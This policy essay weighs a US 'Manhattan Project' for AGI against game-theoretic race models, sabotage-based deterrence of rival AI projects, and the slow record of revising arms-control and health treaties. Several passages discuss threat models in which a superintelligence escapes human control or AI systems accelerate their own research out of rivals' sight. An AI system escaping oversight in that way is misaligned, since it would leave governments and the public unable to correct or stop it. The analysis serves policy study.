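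The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wanted a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *2024 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* sets a very high bar for success, because the systems would have to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also wanted the Pentagon to issue a "DX" priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill Pentagon orders before those of other customers.

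The recommendation includes no budget, site, deadline or safety conditions. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that being first was critical for the United States. He thought the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The commission's next annual list, USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations*, opens instead with a proposal for a single agency to deal with Chinese evasion of export controls and sanctions.

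President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), also invokes the wartime project, calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." It says the United States is in a race for technological dominance. But the order sets up a research platform. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Energy Department will combine federal scientific data with its national laboratories' supercomputers, train AI models for science, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

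The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads the mission across 17 laboratories, with oversight from the White House science office. The executive order behind it tells the president's science adviser to look for ways to collaborate with other countries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee.

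*Trump Launches AI-Powered "Genesis Mission" to Revolutionize American Scientific Discovery* points out that the order commits no new money and uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" four times.

| | Manhattan Project | Commission's programme (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI, before China | Faster scientific research |
| Who does the work | Army, with contractors and universities | AI, cloud and data-centre companies under contract | National laboratories, with companies and universities |
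| Money | About $2 billion | Multi-year funding, no amount given | No new funds in the order |
| Sign of success | A test explosion | AI that beats the best people at every task | A platform that works on real scientific problems |

The commission's programme is a crash programme to build advanced AI, but it lacks a clear test of success, since no single experiment could show that a system beats every expert at everything. The Genesis Mission borrows the Manhattan Project's name but looks more like the laboratories' ordinary work. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them better. On that view, the Genesis Mission's resemblance to ordinary laboratory work would be less of a problem.

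### What a government could add

Money was one of the main things the wartime government supplied. In 1944 the project took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output, a share that would be about $125 billion today. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned nearly six times as much capital spending for 2026, about $725 billion. Some of that will be spent abroad or on things other than AI, but the four companies are clearly not waiting for a government to finance their data centres.

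*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence are already under way. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote it.

A government could still add things that companies can't buy. It could make rival developers pool their chips instead of each training a similar model, and speed up permits for power plants. It could also offer classified data and protect model weights as securely as it protects weapons.

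The DX rating can move the government's order to the front of the queue, but it can't make factories produce more chips this year, and most of the factories that matter are in Taiwan, outside the reach of American priority orders. The rating would also delay chips for the companies doing the work, unless the government bought the chips for them.

Military security could also shrink the project's pool of talent. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos were refugees, and American AI companies rely heavily on foreign researchers whom a vetting office might turn away. The advantage of being first may also be short-lived. Windows on Theory argues that the cost of achieving any particular advance falls exponentially with time, so achieving it first costs far more than achieving it later. AI efficiency improves several-fold a year, so a crash programme would be paying a very high price for a lead of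 a year or two, which is worthwhile only if that lead is decisive.

### Gibbons on haste and custody

In September 2026 Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, argued in War on the Rocks that the nuclear comparison pushes AI policy in the wrong direction. She begins by comparing an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of AI companies, who decide almost alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company heads answer to investors and shareholders.

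Gibbons next compares AI with nuclear "surety", the Pentagon's term for the practices that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and in authorised hands. Armies guard warheads and hope never to use them, whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. She cites the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that surety is much harder for AI. She wants stricter test environments, and possibly delays in releasing stronger models and tight limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

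Her criticism of the Manhattan Project itself begins with Einstein's regret over the letter to Roosevelt. She thinks the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and talk of a race makes it seem that a country doesn't have that time.

Parts of Gibbons's argument could support a state programme, though. If frontier models need the same custody as warheads, a government laboratory is more likely to provide it than a company that sells access to the public. If unelected executives hold too much power, one solution is to hand the decisions to officials whom voters can remove. Gibbons prefers oversight and regulation that cover every developer, which would also address both problems without signalling to rivals that a race is under way.

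### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the case for a race on its own terms. Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University do not argue that superintelligence is possible or that it would escape control. They borrow the beliefs of people like Aschenbrenner, who want an American project, and argue that those beliefs make a race self-defeating. Their reasoning runs as follows:

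1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. Governments know this, and act rationally to survive.
3. A government that sees a rival close to success will therefore try to steal the work or attack the project.
4. An advantage that large requires AI to improve very suddenly, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
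5. Whoever controls the system will also hold overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the country that wins.
6. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

Advocates make the first two statements themselves and can escape the argument by giving one up, but this also removes much of the reason to race. If AI improves gradually, for instance, other countries can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. The argument applies less to the commission's version than to Aschenbrenner's because the commission's target is AGI, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it developed it first. The argument hardly applies to the Genesis Mission.

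The prediction of theft or attack rests partly on a dilemma. If spies can get into the American project, as they did at Los Alamos, rivals will keep pace. If they can't, rivals may have to attack to avoid losing. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to escape this dilemma. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or rivals might think they could win, which would mean a race too close for anyone to slow down for safety. They also cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

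Nuclear history gives this prediction only modest support. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites, but only in countries that had no nuclear weapons to strike back with. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a bomb only lets a country deter its enemies, whereas superintelligence would let it defeat them, so rivals would accept greater risks to stop it. But those rivals would be attacking before the project succeeded, and the country could still retaliate.

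The claim about control is stronger. It rests only on the point that a system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of, so it holds however likely a system is to escape. A race also diverts money and attention from control research. The danger to democracy is harder to judge because it depends on who would run the project and what laws Congress passed beforehand.

Governments could reach the cooperation in the final step in what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Suppose that two countries each score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should hold back too if:

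10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. (The numbers are from the paper, but its table lists them in an order that, read the usual way, would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If a government expects to win the race safely and scores that outcome 9 instead of 2, it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it scores the outcome 10 or more, it has no reason to hold back, however much it trusts its rival. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

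A worked example in the same paper is less encouraging than the table. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same. Counting the risks of war and of a coup at home would lower that threshold. If racing carried a 40 per cent chance of disaster, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. The more dangerous leaders think racing is, the less reliable inspections need to be, but the leaders who most want to race probably think it is fairly safe.

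Inspectors must also be able to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman share the critics' doubts about arms control for AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its size. That was plausible in 2024, but companies now build enormous data centres to train models they sell to the public, and the two kinds of project would look the same from a satellite. Katzke and Futerman concede, as Belfield does, that distributed training or better algorithms would make control harder still.

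The wartime project also casts doubt on the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States raced for years against a German programme that had never become serious. Such mistakes could make a race more likely than the model predicts, even if both governments would rather hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how self-interest could instead lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

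### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to attack a bid for dominance, but they propose using that threat as a deterrent. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because other great powers would try to stop it. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, each power watches the others' AI projects. If one makes an aggressive bid for sole control, the others sabotage it, perhaps with a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run, or in the worst case by bombing data centres. Because each government knows this in advance, none makes the attempt.

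*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI powers already deter one another in this way, but that governments need to keep the situation stable. It recommends that governments tell each other which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. It also recommends that the United States make more of its own chips, adopt AI weapons, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists, so it is not a plan for restraint in general.

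The main objection is that the threat needs a trigger that both sides can see. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, and its meaning is clear. A bid for AI dominance has no equally clear signal. Rivals can see the size of a data centre, but companies keep building larger ones for commercial reasons. The step that would matter most, AI systems speeding up AI research by themselves, would happen on servers that rivals can't inspect. A government that acts on size alone might bomb an ordinary business, but if it waits for proof it might act too late. The threatened country also can't know what to avoid if nobody has defined the trigger.

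Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They count setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among their "wicked problems", which have no clear boundaries or test of success. Even if the threat already works by default, it hasn't stopped companies from planning hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Perhaps that is because nobody regards their projects as bids for dominance, but then it is unclear what would count as one.

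*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers made their systems very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a small misjudgement could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

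Letting rivals see into data centres would make MAIM safer, but the same access would help inspectors verify a treaty. If governments could agree to that access, they might not need to threaten each other's data centres. If they can't, each will have to rely on spies, and for most of the Second World War spies missed how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb.

### Stopping a project once it starts

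A single authority can, in principle, stop a project with one decision, as Germany's leaders did in 1942 when they decided that a bomb would take too long. AI companies find it harder to stop because each fears that a rival will carry on. Companies do sometimes hold back, and Gibbons mentions that OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model in 2026. But a government that owned every frontier project in the country could stop them all at once.

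The economic historian Adam Tooze adds a financial reason to expect companies to carry on. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that debt, profit and speculation drive today's race but did not drive the wartime project. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping the AI boom might cause one. A publicly funded programme would not face that pressure.

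The American project, however, continued after the reason for it disappeared. A Common Dreams article opposing a second Manhattan Project says that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds many of the scientists' reasons for continuing "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today, and thinks people will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is possible.

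Secrecy also kept out people who might have asked for a pause. Central control made it easy for a president to stop the project but very hard for anyone else to question it. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, began asking about the plutonium factory in Washington State. He stopped when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he used it.

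An AI programme would be easier to slow down if Congress set public conditions in advance for pausing it, gave outsiders the right to see test results, and paid for the work with public money. The commission asked for none of these. The contracts it proposed would go to companies that already depend on investors, so a president who wanted to slow down would still have to consider the stock market and officials who had promised to build advanced AI before China.

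## Can a badly chosen model be corrected later?

A president can stop a crash programme with an order, and Congress can cut its funding. Treaties and international agencies are much harder to undo. The critics' warnings about misfit would matter much less if governments could replace an unsuitable model soon after noticing the problem.

### How an early choice persists

Lock-in is the tendency of an institution to last after the reasons for it have gone. One cause is the procedure for changing it. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every member with a seat on the IAEA's 35-seat board. The same governments must then ratify it. More than 30 governments can therefore each block a change. If 30 governments decided independently, and each was 95 per cent likely to agree, the chance that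 all of them would agree is:

0.95^30 ≈ 21 per cent

Real governments influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but members have never amended the treaty.

Budgets and staffing also slow correction. For years IAEA inspectors concentrated on Canada, Japan and West Germany because the rules tied inspections to the amount of nuclear material, although few people suspected those countries of building a bomb. The agency now estimates how quickly each state could get bomb material by each possible route, and watches the quickest routes most closely. This change needed no new legal powers, but it still took years. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff began standardising the method in 2019 and had applied it to 45 states by mid-2025.

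Some people also defend a rule because they profit from it. A company that has paid to comply may like the burden the rule puts on new competitors.

Finally, companies can design products to fall just within whatever limit a rule sets. The American chip controls of October 2022 depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with that speed cut to just below the limit. The Commerce Department changed the test a year later. It could act that quickly because it didn't need any other government's consent.

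### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The IAEA's response to Iraq's hidden programme is the best precedent for correction. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues reconstructed it for the US Energy Department in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010). They explain that the agency first used the powers it already had. In 1992 its board changed the rules so that states would report the design of a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived.

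Wider access required a new agreement. After legal studies and field trials, a committee of member states negotiated from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The IAEA had published the earlier model agreement, which confined inspectors to certain points at declared sites, 25 years before. Nobody fixed this weakness before a war exposed it in Iraq, and the fix then took six years.

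Rosenthal and colleagues credit the new measures to American leadership, the IAEA's technical work and shared alarm about Iraq and North Korea. Iraq had just lost a war and could not obstruct the talks. The nuclear-weapon states also accepted some of the measures, though China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their links with states without nuclear weapons. Countries with large nuclear industries won concessions. For example, states must routinely report exports of specialised equipment but not imports, and the lists of equipment to report leave out dual-use goods.

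An attempt to repair an AI treaty might have few of these advantages. A country caught hiding a training run is unlikely to have just lost a war, and the current American government opposes centralised international control of AI.

Each state also decides whether to accept the protocol. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. The United States signed in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iraq brought it into force in 2012. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 to 2021, but never brought it into force. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making it the standard because joining is voluntary. The EU (2026) already calls it part of the "current verification standard".

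Even a modest correction can take decades to reach every state. In 2005 the IAEA's board replaced a text that excused states with very little nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. Twenty years later, 13 states still used the old version, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about them.

### Health rules that bind by default

The WHO's members adopted international rules on disease in 1951. By the time SARS appeared, these covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report the new disease. Members had agreed in 1995 that the rules needed revision, but they made little progress until the 2003 epidemic. They adopted new regulations in May 2005, which took effect in June 2007, according to Bahrain's Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*.

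COVID-19 led to another revision. Members approved amendments in June 2024, more than four years after the outbreak began, and these took effect in September 2025. Among other changes, they created a "pandemic emergency" category, as ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025) explains.

The WHO's procedure is much faster than the IAEA's because it binds governments that do nothing. According to a UK Parliament answer, Britain had ten months to reject the 2024 amendments or enter reservations. Policy Circle counts 11 rejections among the 196 parties, so about 185 accepted at least some of the changes within 16 months. Governments have to opt in to the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which had reached 144 states after 28 years.

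Silence is a weak kind of consent, though, and the procedure can't bind a government that objects. The United States rejected the amendments, according to South Centre (2025). An AI agreement with the same procedure could quickly take effect in most of the world and still leave out the country with the most frontier developers. The WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement will depend on the slower method of ratification.

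### The five recognised nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its nuclear weapons. Governments have worked around the date instead of changing it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main trade restriction in 2008 but has not exempted Pakistan. In turn, India accepted more safeguards on civilian sites, and its additional protocol took effect in 2014.

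Keeping the list of recognized nuclear-weapon states fixed has some benefits. If a successful test earned a country recognition, more countries would have a reason to test. States also value a treaty partly because others can't easily rewrite it.

A fixed list of countries in an AI treaty would go out of date much faster, since developers elsewhere would soon reach the level it was based on. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the same duties to any country whose companies cross a threshold.

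### A borrowed model that one government rejected

The weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention became undeniable in 1992, when Russia admitted the secret Soviet weapons programme. Members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told them that his government would not support the draft even with changes.

In a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the negotiators had taken as their model, was a poor fit for biological weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can list them and treat any undeclared plant as suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens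 of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would have seen a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley also feared that the inspections would put trade secrets and American biodefence work at risk.

More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just backed the draft as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Some wanted to go ahead without the United States. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, saw no sense in that because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the Clinton administration's policy on biological weapons, wrote that the administration would have embraced the protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva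 Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Even with American support, the talks might have failed over other disputes, since at least one delegation wanted members to dissolve their export controls.

Mahley promised to explore alternatives over the next several months. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Twenty-five years later the convention still has no inspectors. A working group has spent four years on verification and six other subjects, and has scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. The working group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027, where Pugwash wants members to consider a permanent institution, a verification regime and regular scientific reviews (*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, 2026).

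Mahley may have been right about the draft, but rejecting it left nothing in its place. Critics of an IAEA for AI risk the same outcome if their preferred alternatives are slow to arrive. His test is also useful for AI. Frontier training currently resembles chemical manufacturing, with a limited number of large, recognisable sites, but it will look more like biology as training a given capability gets cheaper.

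### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy began as a report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. They wanted an international authority to own uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

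The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with states first banning and destroying the bombs and then discussing controls. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the vote achieved nothing. The plan depended on only one country having weapons to give up, and that ceased to be true when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

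The IAEA opened 11 years after the Baruch Plan failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. Both left national programmes in place and tried to check or limit them. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

It is harder to say that Baruch's design caused the failure. His terms gave Soviet leaders a good reason to refuse, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and growing hostility might have defeated even a fairer plan. The case does suggest that a first proposal can use up the short period when governments are willing to consider unusual ideas.

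### These delays beside the pace of AI

| Institution | Failure | Remedy | Years | States that accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Hidden Iraqi programme, found in 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 | 144 of 191 by 2025 |
| Health regulations | SARS, 2003 | New regulations, 2005 | 2, and 4 to take effect | 196 today |
| Health regulations | COVID-19, from the end of 2019 | Amendments, 2024 | More than 4, and nearly 6 to take effect | About 185 of 196 |
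| Non-Proliferation Treaty | India's test, 1974 | No change to the list | 52 so far | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet programme, admitted in 1992 | No inspectors | 34 so far | More than 50 of about 55 negotiators backed the draft |
| International control of atomic energy | Baruch Plan, 1946 | IAEA, 1957; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 11 and 24 | Nearly every state joined the treaty |

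Chip inspectors might lose track of a given AI capability in two to six years, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Of the remedies in the table, only the response to SARS took effect in comfortably less than six years. If training efficiency tripled each year, a training run that needed 32,000 chips would need about 44 after six years, the time between the discovery in Iraq and the Additional Protocol.

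The table overstates the problem in one way, because it counts only major reforms. The IAEA's board tightened the design rules within about a year of the discovery in Iraq, and AI regulators with similar powers could act as quickly. But nobody can correct a failure until somebody notices it. SARS was obvious within months, whereas Iraq's programme stayed hidden for years.

### Writing the correction into the rules

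Negotiators can put the details that are likely to change somewhere easier to amend than the treaty itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in an annex, which its members can change without each having to ratify the changes. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added that family of agents in November 2019, and the addition took effect for all of them in June 2020. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further by requiring its members to review the science at least every four years and letting them tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus.

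Some AI laws already let officials change a compute threshold without passing a new law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10^25 operations unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations. Ministers can revise that decree.

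California's SB 53, passed in 2025, writes the threshold of 10^26 operations into the statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the legislature can ignore the advice. The first American rule to use the 10^26 threshold, President Biden's 2023 order, has since been revoked.

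Reviewers also have to know whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. As companies train ever larger models, a fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary ones, so it may need to rise. But training is also becoming more efficient, and a threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability may need to fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. California asks its officials to keep the definition at the frontier, so its review will tend to raise the threshold. That suits a law about the largest developers, but a chip agency trying to keep a particular capability away from terrorists would need to lower it.

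An expiry date forces a decision on whether to keep a law or treaty. Utah's AI law, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, took effect in May 2024 and was due to lapse a year later. Legislators narrowed the disclosure duty in 2025 and extended the law to July 2027. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent in return for stronger reviews every five years. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to use a future deadline to press for disarmament. The reviews depend on consensus, and the one in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

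An expiry date can also end a rule that people still need. The New START treaty allowed only one extension, and it lapsed in February 2026 with no successor. An AI treaty could avoid that by staying in force until its members agreed on a replacement, but then any member that preferred the old terms could refuse to negotiate.

Rules that are easy to revise can be weakened as easily as improved. Anthropic, for example, softened its promise to pause. The classified threshold in Trump's order of June 2026 may be the easiest to change, but outsiders can't tell whether a change is an improvement. Publishing each threshold with the reasons for it would slow officials down a little and let other people catch their mistakes.

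Most of these clauses let officials change a number but not what they measure. If compute stops being a useful guide to danger, a lower compute threshold won't help much. The 1997 reform mattered most because it let inspectors look for evidence outside the accounts. An AI agreement would need a similar power to add kinds of evidence, such as tests of finished models or records of how companies use their chips, without needing every parliament's approval again.
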